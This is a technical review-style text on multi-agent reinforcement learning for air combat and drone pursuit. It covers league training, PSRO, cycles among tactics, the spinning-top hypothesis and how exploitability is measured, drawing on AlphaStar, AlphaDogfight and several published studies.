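A second set of experiments explains why main agents still play so many games against their current selves. The team trained main agents alone and varied the method of choosing opponents. They measured forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
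|---|---|---|
| Current self | 1,519 | 46% |
| Past versions, uniform | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current self, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

Training an agent against its current self made it strong, but it lost more than half its games against at least one earlier version. Training only against past versions largely prevented this problem but produced a much weaker agent. Splitting training equally between the two gave both advantages, and the full league's main agents use a similar mixture.

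### Policy-space response oracles

AlphaStar's designers decided in advance what each role should aim at. The PSRO algorithm of Lanctot and colleagues, short for policy-space response oracles, calculates the targets instead. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response, and in practice it is a run of reinforcement learning. Each round has four steps:

1. Play every policy on one side against every policy on the other, and record the average results in a payoff table.
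2. Solve the table as if it were the whole game. This gives a mixture of existing policies for each side.
3. For each side, train a new policy against the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the table and start again.

Suppose, for example, that the table already contains the attacker's policies of pressing and lagging and the defender's policies of holding and reversing. In the solution worked out earlier, the attacker presses one time in three, the defender holds two times in three, and the attacker averages 1/3.

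In the third step, a new attacker trains against a defender who holds in two thirds of fights and reverses in the rest. Pressing and lagging both score 1/3 against this mixture, so the new attacker gains nothing by copying either. Suppose it discovers a third option, climbing briefly to lose closing speed before dropping back behind the defender. In this invented example, the climb scores +1 against a defender who holds and 0 against one who reverses, for an average of 2/3. A new defender trains at the same time against the attacker's mixture, and let's say it finds nothing better than what it has. The table becomes:

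| Payoff to the attacker | Defender holds | Defender reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker presses | +1 | −1 |
| Attacker lags | 0 | +1 |
| Attacker climbs | +1 | 0 |

In the new solution, the attacker lags half the time and climbs the other half, while the defender holds half the time and reverses the other half. The attacker now averages 1/2. Pressing gets no weight because climbing does at least as well against either defence. In the next round, new defenders will train only against attackers that lag or climb.

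Pressing stays in the table, though, so if a later defender can no longer counter it, the results in the first step will show the loss and the solution can give pressing some weight again. Fictitious self-play is the special case in which the second step weights every policy equally, regardless of the results.

If neither side's training finds a policy that improves on the current value, the two mixtures are an equilibrium of the whole game, not just of the table, provided the training would have found a better policy if one existed. If the attacker's training had missed the climb, the procedure would have stopped at a value of 1/3, and the table would have wrongly appeared complete.

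The table also takes a lot of computation to fill in, because each pairing takes many fights to estimate. With 20 policies on each side there are 400 pairings, and adding one policy to each side adds 41 more. This is one reason developers often keep the loop of training and adding policies but replace the table with something that takes less computation. Vinyals and colleagues describe their league as related to PSRO, with fixed targets for each role instead of a solved mixture.

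### What Heron meant by a league

Air-combat developers use "league" more loosely than AlphaStar's designers did. Heron, which won the AlphaDogfight Trials, is the most important case and one of the least documented. Its developers described a league of over 100 agents with different goals and architectures. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview*, Heron's vice president Brett Darcey calls the league "pretty similar" to AlphaStar's.

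According to Darcey, Heron began with soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that reuses old experience, but the agent stopped improving. Around February or March 2020, the team switched to proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy, and more or less restarted training. The reward was simple and depended mainly on track angle and distance to the target. By Darcey's count, the agent that Heron entered had 31 years of simulated flight time.

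The interviewer cites another figure from a public question-and-answer session, four billion steps over five weeks. Darcey says he thinks a step was a tenth of a second, which would make the total a little under 13 years. Either the steps were longer than he remembered or the 31 years includes other training. The fights last five minutes at most, so even 13 years is a lot of practice.

It is unclear whether the league had exploiters. "Differing goals" could mean that some agents trained only to beat others, or that all of them trained to win but under rewards that weighted aim and position differently. Darcey doesn't mention exploiters in the interview, and his account of how the team chose its agent sounds more like a tournament. He says the league was competitive and Heron picked the winners. Heron's best-known tactic, a head-on gun attack, came out of this process after ordinary manoeuvring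 between well-matched agents had started ending in draws.

A tournament promotes agents that do well against the current field. An agent that beats the leader but loses to every other agent would rank near the bottom, and the developers might discard it. AlphaStar's league would have kept it permanently as a training opponent.

Heron's 16 to 4 win over Lockheed Martin can't be credited to the league alone. Darcey blames the earlier plateau on the learning algorithm. He also says that several rivals had caught up by the summer and that he isn't sure Heron would have won a final held in June or July.

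### League-play with frozen opponents

*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes its "league-play" in much more detail. The study simulates teams that mix F-16s with A-4 Skyhawks, slower jets that handle well at low altitude. Each aircraft type has three control policies with different rewards. One manoeuvres into position behind an enemy, one attacks, and one keeps its distance. A commander policy chooses which of the three each aircraft uses.

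The control policies train in one-against-one fights. In the final stage, league play, they face frozen opponents from self-play. These opponents are drawn at random from all three kinds of control policy, so they are more varied than snapshots of a single agent would be. But none of them trained to beat the agent they face, so the pool has no exploiters in AlphaStar's sense.

After league-play, the F-16's attack policy won 64% of its fights against its earlier version from the self-play stage and lost 15%. The A-4's won 56% and lost 19%. The remaining fights were draws. Both policies improved, but the later versions had also trained for longer, and the earlier versions had been in their training pools. The study doesn't test the same amount of extra self-play without the mixed opponents, so its results don't show how much league-play contributed.

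The team results have a similar limitation. The commander trained in three-against-three fights and won 90% of those, 87% of five-against-five fights and 83% of ten-against-ten fights, over 1,000 episodes each. Its opponents flew with control policies from the same league-play stage but chose among them at random, with probabilities of 70% for attack, 20% for positioning and 10% for defence. The results therefore show that choosing a manoeuvre to fit the situation beats choosing one at random. The study doesn't include an opposing commander trained to beat this one, which would be a much harder test.

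### PSRO without the table

*Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to PSRO. It trains one small drone to catch another of equal ability in an arena of 3.6 by 4.8 metres. The pursuer wins if the drones' centres come within 10 centimetres of each other, and the evader wins if it lasts ten seconds. Either drone loses if it leaves the arena.

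The AMSPB-P method trains thirteen generations of pursuers and evaders. Each new pursuer or evader faces a mixture of all the opponents from earlier generations, and simple hand-written controllers stay in both pools throughout. Before each generation, the method skips the payoff table and measures only how the latest policy fares against each member of the opposing pool. It then spreads 70% of the sampling weight equally over that pool and divides the other 30% in proportion to the square of each member's success against that policy. These measurements use about 6% as many simulation steps as the competitive training.

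The saving changes the mixture of opponents that the policies train against. PSRO uses the mixture that best limits how well any policy in the table can do against it. AMSPB-P gives more weight to opponents that the latest policy does badly against. This is closer to the mixture for AlphaStar's main agents, but AMSPB-P also spreads a large share evenly across all opponents so that no old one disappears.

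Sánchez Roncero and colleagues compared this with uniform sampling from the same kind of pool and with training against only the latest opponent. They ran training three times with each method and tested the final policies against those from the other two methods. Their balanced score is the lower of the pursuer's and the evader's win rates, so a method scores well only if both sides are strong.

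| Training opponents | Usual starting positions | Varied starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Whole pool, uniform | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Whole pool, partly prioritized | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The prioritized version had one odd weakness. It struggled to catch an evader that hovered. The sampling rule treated hovering, circling and figure-eight evaders as one opponent with one win rate. Success against the two moving evaders lowered the priority of all three, so the pursuer got too little practice against the hovering one. When the team gave hovering its own entry, the pursuer caught hovering drones again. A league can measure a weakness only if it records those results separately from results against opponents the agent handles well.

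The team also flew the policies on real drones weighing about 40 grams, with a motion-capture system supplying positions. They set the capture distance at 15 centimetres because the propeller guards would touch first at shorter distances. The AMSPB-P pursuer caught hovering and circling drones in all ten flights and a manually controlled drone in all three. It caught its own method's evader in all five flights, but it caught the uniform method's evader in only two of five and left the arena in two others. The AMSPB-P evader escaped manual and scripted pursuers every time, but was caught in two of three flights by the pursuer trained only on the latest opponent, which came from the weakest method in simulation. Three flights are too few to overturn the simulated ranking, but they show that a lower-ranked opponent can still beat a higher-ranked one.

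AMSPB-P has no exploiters in AlphaStar's sense. Each policy is trained to do well against a whole mixture of opponents, and no pursuer is trained only against the evader that the team would deploy.

### An evolving pool beyond visual range

*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* studies long-range combat between two teams of two aircraft, with four missiles per aircraft. The battlefield is 200 kilometres long and 100 wide, and a fight can last fifteen minutes. The paper's method, ACE-MAPPO, has two populations that are easy to confuse.

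One of them is temporary and helps the learner search for improvements. Every 20 training episodes, the software makes five slightly altered copies of the learner's network and flies each in ten fights. If the best copy clearly outscores the learner, the software moves the learner's network part of the way towards it. The copies fight the same opponents as the learner, so they aren't trained to beat the learner itself.

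The other population is the opponent pool, which holds up to 50 policies. An opponent's difficulty is its win rate against the rule-based expert that started the pool. The software mostly draws opponents whose difficulty is near a target. Each time a test shows the learner beating the expert in more than half their fights, the target rises by 0.01, up to 0.8, and the learner's current policy can enter the pool.

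This arrangement moves the learner smoothly from easy opponents to hard ones, but it would exclude the kind of opponent that AlphaStar's league was built to produce. A policy that always beat the learner but usually lost to the rule-based expert would fail the entry test. If someone added it to the pool anyway, the software would rarely choose it once the target level had risen, because of its low difficulty score. When the pool is full, the software removes the policies whose difficulty is furthest from the learner's, so it might delete this one. The software also cannot distinguish between policies that have the same score but fly in completely different ways.

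In training, the learner's win rate levelled off at about 90% after some 1,000 of the 2,500 episodes. The study also removed parts of the method one at a time. The agent trained without the changing pool also had a high win rate, which the study attributes to overfitting because that agent faced only opponents of fixed difficulty. Comparing the two win rates therefore can't show how much the pool helped. To measure that, the two agents would have to fight each other or the same unfamiliar opponent.

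### How far an exploiter searches

Late in AlphaStar's training, the main exploiters won less often. Vinyals and colleagues take this, along with the main agents' improving results against 17 held-out strategies, as a sign that the main agents had become robust. But exploiters would also win less often if the remaining weaknesses were too hard for them to find, so the league's win rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

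Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, favour the second explanation. They rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters became less able to beat the main agent as training went on. They suggest that an exploiter, which starts out imitating humans, has to explore the whole space of strategies, and that it is less likely to find one that works as the main agent gets stronger.

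To fix this, they assigned some exploiters specific strategies. One type starts as a copy of the main agent and tries to improve on a strategy that already wins for the main agent. The other type starts from the imitation network and tries a human strategy that the main agent carries out poorly, since the league has probably hardly explored it. Each exploiter trains only on its assigned strategy until its next reset.

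After five days of training, a main agent that had faced these exploiters did better against its toughest opponent than one whose exploiters were assigned strategies at random, which in turn did better than one whose exploiters were assigned none. So the original exploiters had been missing weaknesses. In the main comparison, after ten days, the new main agent's lowest win rate against any model in either league was 44%, while the rebuilt AlphaStar's was 1%. This difference is harder to interpret than the five-day results, because some of it must come from the new agent having also learned to predict what its opponent was building.

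The original AlphaStar had undiscovered weaknesses as well. Huang and colleagues report that, in recorded games, Grandmaster players beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive towers built near the opponent's base. The AlphaStar team had itself given a cannon rush as an example of the held-out strategies it trained as tests. Presumably the trained version was less effective than the one people played.

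Computing power also limits the search. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to run AlphaStar's league while learning from games at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's rate and producing them at a seventy-third. The agents kept getting stronger, but over five days the league developed very little variety of strategy. The Zerg-against-Zerg match-up may have been part of the cause. Air-combat studies often have far less computing power. ACE-MAPPO's training curves cover 2,500 episodes, while each agent in AlphaStar's league had 16,000 games running at once.

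More computing doesn't make up for a bad starting point. An AlphaStar agent trained without human data reached an Elo rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for one trained with all the uses of human data and 418 for the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that fights well on the ground. Building aircraft and using them badly makes its results worse, so it learns to avoid aircraft long before it could discover how to use them well. An air-combat agent can fail to learn a pilot's unusual manoeuvre for the same reason, if flying it badly is worse than not flying it. AMSPB-P is more exposed to this problem than AlphaStar's league was, because each new generation starts from the previous one's network.

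An exploiter can find only the weaknesses that its own controls let it attack. AlphaStar's agents could take at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds, so no exploiter could test how they would fare against a faster player. In the F-16 and A-4 study, the commander can only switch between three fixed control policies, and its designers acknowledge that this may make it less adaptable in new situations. ACE-MAPPO's agents choose one of ten commands at a time, including turning by 30° or 60°, climbing, diving and launching a missile, but they have no command for a climbing turn. If the trained agent handled a steady climbing turn badly, an exploiter limited to those commands would be unlikely to discover it.

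## Tactics that beat one another in a cycle

An agent that learns to beat an exploiter may not be better overall. The change that defeats the exploiter can make the agent vulnerable to a tactic it used to handle, and countering that tactic can bring back the first weakness. How often this happens depends on both the game and the training.

### Transitive and nontransitive games

One agent beats another if it wins more than half of their fights, counting a draw as half a win. A game is transitive if, whenever agent A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. It is nontransitive if any three possible agents form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

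Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, use a stricter definition. They can score a pairing by how far the win probability lies from one half,

$$\phi(A,B) = P(A \text{ beats } B) - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and they call a game transitive only if every agent has a rating $f$ such that $\phi(A,B) = f(A) - f(B)$ for every pair. If A wins 60% of its fights with B, and B wins 60% of its fights with C, then A must win exactly 70% against C.

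A game can fail this test and still have no cycles. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) centres on this distinction. The Elo system itself is an example, because it multiplies odds. If A has 3-to-1 odds against B, and B has 3-to-1 odds against C, then A has 9-to-1 odds against C, or a 90% chance of winning. Adding the two 25-point advantages over an even chance would give 100%.

In a purely cyclic game, the other extreme, every agent's gains against some opponents equal its losses against others, so its average score against the whole population is zero.

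Self-play works well in a transitive game because an agent that beats its latest version also beats everything that version could beat, so small wins add up to progress. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that in a nontransitive game, a long series of such wins can bring no improvement.

### An invented example with three tactics

Suppose three agents fly the same aircraft and differ only in how they handle a merge. (The tactics and the numbers are invented.)

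- Head-on: fly straight at the opponent and shoot before passing.
- Early turn: start turning before the pass, to come out behind the opponent.
- Sidestep: move out of the line of fire, then turn after the pass.

The head-on agent usually shoots the early turner, which flies across in front of it. The early turner usually beats the sidestepper, which leaves it plenty of room to turn. The sidestepper usually beats the head-on agent, which misses its shot and flies past. The table gives the probability that the agent in each row wins.

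| | Head-on | Early turn | Sidestep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Early turn | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Sidestep | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Suppose a developer starts with the early turn and trains each new generation against only the latest winner, and each round of training finds the best response.

| Generation | Tactic it learns | Win rate against the previous generation | Win rate against the generation before that |
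|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early turn | | |
| 2 | Head-on | 70% | |
| 3 | Sidestep | 70% | 30% |
| 4 | Early turn | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | Head-on | 70% | 30% |

Generation 4 is the same as generation 1, so after three hundred generations the agent will be no better than it was at the start, even though each generation beat the one before it 70% of the time. A developer who tracked only that win rate would think the agent was steadily improving.

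No single tactic is safe here, but a mixture is. An agent that picks one of the three at random before each fight, with equal odds, wins against any of them with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3) = 0.5.$$

No opponent that uses these three tactics, alone or in any combination, can win more than half its fights against the mixture. But the mixture wins only half its fights against an opponent that always flies head-on, while the sidestep would win 70%. A fourth tactic might beat the mixture, since the calculation covers only the three in the table.

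Real games can have the same structure. In Colonel Blotto, one of the two games Balduzzi and colleagues used to test training methods, each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area takes it, and whoever takes more areas wins. A 4-4-2 split beats 6-3-1, which beats 5-5-0, which beats 4-4-2.

Self-play did worst of the four methods in both games when the researchers counted only its final agent. When they counted every agent from the run, self-play was still worst in the second game, but in Colonel Blotto it slightly outperformed two of the three population methods. So in Colonel Blotto, self-play had found useful tactics during training, and much of its poor result came from keeping only the final agent.

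The best of the four methods was a variant of PSRO that trains each useful agent only against opponents it already beats or ties with. Prioritized sampling does the opposite. Balduzzi and colleagues argue from rock-paper-scissors that if rock trains against paper, which beats it, rock becomes more like scissors, and the population loses variety. They wanted a population that covers as many effective tactics as possible, so their result doesn't show that a developer who has to field a single aircraft policy should ignore its weaknesses.

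### Splitting a payoff table

Most games are neither purely transitive nor purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) describes the same split for any table of pairwise results, under the name Helmholtz-Hodge decomposition. It takes three steps:

1. Subtract one half from every win probability.
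2. Average each row. The average is the agent's rating, and the differences between ratings make up the transitive part.
3. Subtract the transitive part from the table. The remainder is the cyclic part.

In the invented example every row averages zero, so all three agents have the same rating and the whole table is cyclic. Now change one result. Suppose the head-on agent learns to shoot a little earlier and wins 60% of its fights against the sidestepper, up from 30%. After the first step, the table is:

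| | Head-on | Early turn | Sidestep | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 0 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Early turn | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Sidestep | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |

From the ratings alone, the head-on agent should score +0.1 against the early turner and +0.2 against the sidestepper, and the early turner should score +0.1 against the sidestepper. Subtracting these predictions from the actual scores leaves +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, which is the earlier cycle at half its strength.

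But the agents no longer beat one another in a cycle, because the head-on agent beats both of the others. A cyclic part above zero means that results depend on the match-up in a way that a single rating can't capture, but it doesn't prove that any three agents form a cycle. It can even come from the choice of scale. The Elo players above have a small cyclic part when their results are expressed as probabilities, but none when they are expressed as log-odds.

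A table can also hide a cycle if it leaves out one of the agents involved. Without the sidestepper, the head-on agent would look simply better than the early turner. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that it is always possible that an agent that seems dominated belongs to a cycle nobody has fully observed. In an air-combat league, such a cycle could include tactics that none of the members has tried.

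### The spinning-top hypothesis

Cycles would matter less if they occurred only among mediocre agents. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that this is roughly true of the games people play. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents general skill and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies at that level. The top is narrow at its base, where a few strategies lose to everything, widest in the middle, and narrower again towards the best play.

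The argument starts from two features of games that people find engaging. Practice must pay off, so that experienced players generally beat beginners, and players of similar skill must have several styles of play that counter one another. The key claim is that style matters less as players improve, until results at the highest level depend mostly on skill.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove part of this picture. If each player can send the other $n$ bits of information through their moves while either could still win, the game contains a cycle of at least $2^n$ strategies (rounded down). The players can use their moves to announce which strategy they are following, then play out the result the cycle requires. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, which gives a cycle of 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits.

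A dogfight would also qualify. If two aircraft started far apart and each rolled left or right once a second for ten seconds, each could send ten bits, enough for a cycle of 1,024 strategies. Agents wouldn't be trained to fly this way in practice, and Czarnecki and colleagues say that such strategies are weak and that the proof doesn't establish the shape of the top.

Czarnecki and colleagues rely on measurement to establish the spinning-top shape. They compute the Nash equilibrium of a table of results, take the agents in that mixture as the first cluster, remove them and repeat with the rest. The size of a cluster measures how much cycling there is at its level. The three agents in the original example form a single cluster, but after the head-on agent improves, each forms its own. Czarnecki and colleagues report finding the spinning top in all nine real games they examined. *JiangJun*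 (2023) also found it in Xiangqi (Chinese chess), where clusters were largest at middling Elo ratings and shrank towards both ends.

The AlphaStar league fits this pattern less well. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found that the number of nontransitive relations in the league's payoffs correlated strongly with the strength of the strategies, unlike in the board game Hex. This suggests that the league's strongest agents still beat one another in cycles. They may not have reached the narrow top, even though AlphaStar outranked almost every human player.

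### What air combat would need to have in common

Some of the hypothesis's premises fit air combat well. Practice makes pilots and agents better overall, and fighters have recognisable styles, such as trading speed for a tight turn or saving it for a long one. A fight between identical aircraft from a neutral start is also symmetric, as the hypothesis assumes. If one side starts with an advantage, fighting from each start twice with the sides swapped restores the symmetry.

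The narrowing at the top is less certain in air combat. In a board game where both players see everything and take turns, some fixed strategy is safe against every opponent. Fighter aircraft manoeuvre at the same time, and in the earlier example of an attacker choosing to press or lag, neither fixed choice was safe. If the best play in a dogfight also requires mixing choices, the strongest fixed policies could still beat one another in cycles.

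The AlphaDogfight rules probably reduced this problem, because each agent observed its opponent's exact position and attitude and could respond 50 times a second. An agent that recognises a sidestep in time can switch to the counter, which breaks the cycle. Cycles require tactics that commit an aircraft before the other side's choice is clear, so they are more likely to arise from long-range missile shots against an opponent whose intentions are hidden than from a gun fight with full information.

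The hypothesis is also subject to a selection effect. People keep playing games that reward skill and in which no single style always wins, and video game designers adjust the rules to keep them that way. Nobody does this for real air combat, where a weapon that dominates every tactic would remove the cycles, and two weapons that each defeat the aircraft carrying the other could preserve them at every skill level.

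Even if the hypothesis holds, it describes the space of all strategies, so a developer would still need to find out how near the top a particular agent is. Beating the rest of its league isn't enough to show that.

### Cycles, forgetting and chance

A new agent may lose to an old version of itself because their tactics are part of a cycle, or because it has forgotten a skill that was compatible with everything it has learned since. Training a fresh policy against both the old version and the opponent that the new agent learned to beat can help distinguish the two. If the fresh policy beats both, beating one didn't require losing to the other. If it keeps getting worse against one as it improves against the other, a cycle is the better explanation, although too little training or too small a network could produce the same pattern.

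By this standard, the loss of skill in Tang and colleagues' drone evader looks more like forgetting, since an evader trained against a uniform pool could still escape the scripted pursuer. The same goes for the AlphaStar agents that lost to their own past versions. Mixing past versions into the training largely removed that weakness without lowering the agents' Elo rating, so the agents could be just as strong without it.

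Chance alone can produce an apparent cycle. If three agents are equally good, one agent in each pair will still finish ahead unless they tie exactly. Two of the eight possible combinations of winners form a cycle, so a quarter of such trios will appear cyclic. Thirteen equally good agents make 286 trios, and about 71 of them would look like cycles.

A claimed cycle is therefore no more certain than its least certain pairing. An agent with no real advantage will win 14 or more of 20 fights about 6% of the time, but it will win 70 or more of 100 only about one time in 25,000. More fights don't help if the agents and simulator are deterministic and the starting conditions are the same, because every fight will be identical.

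Even when fights are deterministic, a result is weak evidence of which tactic is better if a tiny numerical difference can reverse it. Pope and colleagues found that the outputs of identical networks differed by about one part in a million between graphics processors, which sometimes turned a win into a loss. They retrained their policies with rounded numbers to keep the results consistent.

### What the published tables show

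Lockheed Martin's agent contained separate policies with different flying styles, so its tests could reveal cycles in air combat. Pope and colleagues found that no single policy was best against every opponent and from every starting position. The aggressive shooter, which favors damaging close-range shots, did better from head-on offensive positions, while the control-zone policy, which works its way behind the opponent, did better from neutral ones.

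They also tested two shooters against later versions of the complete agent. The conservative shooter values a gun shot and avoids the opponent's gun equally at any range. The table shows how many of 100 fights each shooter won against four of those versions. The team entered version 9b in the AlphaDogfight final.

| | Version 7 | Version 9b | Version 11a | Version 11b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative shooter | 29 | 26 | 23 | 18 |
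| Aggressive shooter | 21 | 16 | 24 | 26 |

Pope and colleagues count versions 7 and 9b as the most aggressive opponents, and 9b, 11a and 11b as the most defensive. On average, the conservative shooter won 28 fights against the aggressive group and 22 against the defensive group, while the aggressive shooter won 19 and 22 respectively. Which shooter is better seems to depend on the opponent, since the conservative one is better against version 7 and the aggressive one is better against version 11b.

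The evidence for this is modest. A win count near 25 out of 100 has a standard error of about four, and one version belongs to both groups. The researchers also chose the defensive versions for their few losses, and some of those losses are the conservative shooter's wins, so its lower score against them is partly a result of the selection. The aggressive shooter's higher score is contrary to that bias, so it is the more interesting part of the finding.

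These results don't show a cycle. All four versions beat both shooters, winning at least 59 of 100 fights against each. The tests don't include fights between the two shooters or among the four versions, so no three of them all fought one another, and a three-way cycle couldn't have appeared.

In one test, the first version of the agent beat an opponent listed as itself 58 to 18, with the two swapping sides. An agent should win about as often as it loses against itself, so either the opponent was a slightly different version or something in the set-up favoured one of them. Either way, small margins in these tests are hard to trust.

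Chai and colleagues do report a complete table for their simulated F-16s, and it has no cycle, because each generation beat all the earlier ones. The match-up still mattered, since the results don't fit a single rating for each agent. The third generation's odds against the second were about 5 to 1, and the second's against the first were 7 to 1. Under Elo's rule, the third should have won about 62 of its 64 fights with the first, but it won 50. This calculation counts every fight an agent didn't win as a loss, so draws could account for some of the gap.

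Pursuers and evaders have different jobs, so they cannot be ranked directly against each other. One solution is to treat a pursuer and an evader from the same training method as one competitor that plays both roles. When Gavin and Bronz's net-carrying drones are paired this way, the pool-trained pair beats both of the others, and the pair trained on the latest opponent beats the script-trained pair. This rules out a cycle among the three training methods, but not among tactics.

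Sánchez Roncero and colleagues tested all thirteen generations of their drone pursuers against all thirteen generations of evaders. Later pursuers could still catch earlier evaders when training used prioritized sampling from a pool of opponents. This pattern was weaker when training used only the latest opponent, a result the researchers describe as consistent with both forgetting and cycling. The published tables average three training runs, which would blur a cycle if the runs reached the same tactic at different generations. Separate results for each run would therefore be more informative.

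Signs of actual cycles come from simpler games. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) evolved small neural networks to play Pong, a cat-and-mouse chase, and a game with two pursuers and two evaders. Their cat moves twice as fast as the mouse but has a turning radius of at least one metre, while the mouse can change direction instantly. The researchers ran large tournaments and picked the player on each side whose worst result was highest, on a scale where anything below 0.5 is a loss. That worst result was typically between 0.35 and 0.40 for cats and about 0.18 for mice, so even the most robust players lost to at least one opponent.

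That implies a cycle. Any cat fails to catch some mouse, another cat catches that mouse, and so on. With a limited number of players and no unbeaten one, this chain must eventually return to a player already in it. A single scale of skill could not produce such a loop. The same reasoning applies to the other two games, where the highest worst-case results were at most 0.14. It would fail only if an exceptional run, outside the typical ranges that Anne and colleagues report, had produced an unbeaten player.

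One to three well-chosen opponents were typically enough to beat every member of a set of players at least once. Three were enough even against the evaders in the two-against-two game, whose best member typically won about 90% of its contests. The players are small networks that move points around a flat arena for a few seconds, and the spinning-top hypothesis would predict many cycles at that level of skill. Testing its prediction for air combat would require the same kind of complete tournament among strong dogfighting agents, with enough fights in each pairing to distinguish a real advantage from luck.

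## What exploitability is and how it is measured

In the three-tactic example, the agent that always flies head-on and the one that picks a tactic at random both win half their fights on average. But they differ in exploitability, because an opponent that has studied them can beat the first 70% of the time and the second only half the time.

### The definition

The exploitability of a policy is the score of a best response to it, minus the value of the game. If $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the average score of an opponent $\sigma$ against a policy $\pi$, and $v$ is the value of the game to the opponent's side, then

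$$E(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma,\pi) - v.$$

*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition for video fighting games, and *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses it for poker. If the score is the probability of winning, with a draw counted as half a win, a neutral fight between identical aircraft has a value of 0.5. Always flying head-on therefore has an exploitability of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the equal mixture has 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. An agent that some opponent beats every time has the maximum exploitability, 0.5.

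Some published exploitability figures are calculated without subtracting a baseline. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reports the opponent's win rate as exploitability, so a perfectly safe agent would score about 0.5 rather than 0.

When the two sides are unequal, the value is harder to know. In the game of pressing and lagging, the attacker can average 1/3 even against a perfect defender. A defender who always holds the turn lets an attacker who presses score 1, so that defender's exploitability is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. An attacker who always presses lets the defender score 1 instead of the −1/3 expected under perfect play, so that attacker's exploitability is 1 − (−1/3) = 4/3. Nobody knows the value of a real fight between unequal aircraft, but it cancels out when a tester adds the two sides' exploitabilities, which leaves the sum of the two best responses' scores. In the example, both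 sums are 2, since 2/3 + 4/3 = 1 + 1. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses this sum, known as NashConv.

### Average results, overfitting and noise

Playing an agent against a strong opponent may reveal very little about how exploitable it is. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent for 100,000 games of Leduc poker, a version of poker small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, and matched it against an almost unexploitable opponent. That opponent won only about 30% of what a best response would have won, because it played safely and did not target the agent's mistakes. The trained agent was slightly more exploitable than one that played at random, according to the exact calculation.

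Two agents can also perform equally well in direct matches but differ in exploitability. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) compared a new training method with an existing one on a thirteen-card bidding game and found no difference in head-to-head win rates. However, opponents trained to beat each agent gained about 0.17, summed over the two seats, against agents trained with the new method and 0.36 against agents trained with the existing one. These results varied a lot between training runs.

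An agent that does as well against unfamiliar opponents as against familiar ones hasn't overfitted, but it can still be highly exploitable if none of those opponents was looking for its weaknesses. A loss to any opponent, familiar or not, is evidence of exploitability. Heron's 16 wins in 20 fights suggest that Lockheed Martin's agent had an exploitability of at least 0.3, though so few fights leave the estimate uncertain. The knockout rounds give no such figure for Heron's agent, because it won them all.

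Resistance to noise is also different from resistance to exploitation. *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques* (2023) trained simulated aircraft with noise in their position and heading data. In 1,000 fights from random starting positions, one self-play agent won 726, lost 99 and tied 175 against an agent trained without self-play. The self-play agent's exploitability remains unknown, because the noise was not chosen to expose its weaknesses and the opponent was not trained to exploit them. With ties counted as half-wins, the self-play agent scored 81%, so the other agent's exploitability was at least about 0.31, assuming that the starting positions favoured neither side.

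### Why a dogfight has no exact answer

To calculate a best response exactly, a program must find the opponent's best choice at every point where the opponent might have to make one. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, compared with about $10^{160}$ for no-limit hold'em. The exact method also works for some games larger than toy problems. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released exact calculations for five large games and used them to compare more than 7,000 training runs.

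A dogfight is much larger. Each aircraft can make 15,000 decisions under the AlphaDogfight rules, and each decision sets four continuous controls. Full information helps a little, because the best move depends only on the current situation as long as the target has no memory. But it takes 12 numbers to describe one aircraft's position, velocity, attitude and rotation, so two aircraft need 24. Dividing each number's range into ten steps gives $10^{24}$ situations. Even if a computer could fill in such a grid, it would be too coarse to be useful, because its headings would be 36° apart and the gun cone is only 2° wide.

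### Training an exploiter against a frozen agent

In practice, testers estimate exploitability with reinforcement learning:

1. Freeze the target agent's policy.
2. Train a fresh agent, the exploiter, only to beat it.
3. Stop the exploiter's training and fly it against the target in new fights.
4. Report the exploiter's win rate, or subtract the value of the game to get exploitability.

An exploitability test keeps the target fixed, so the result describes one finished policy. An exploiter in a league has a similar role, but the main agent it plays against keeps learning.

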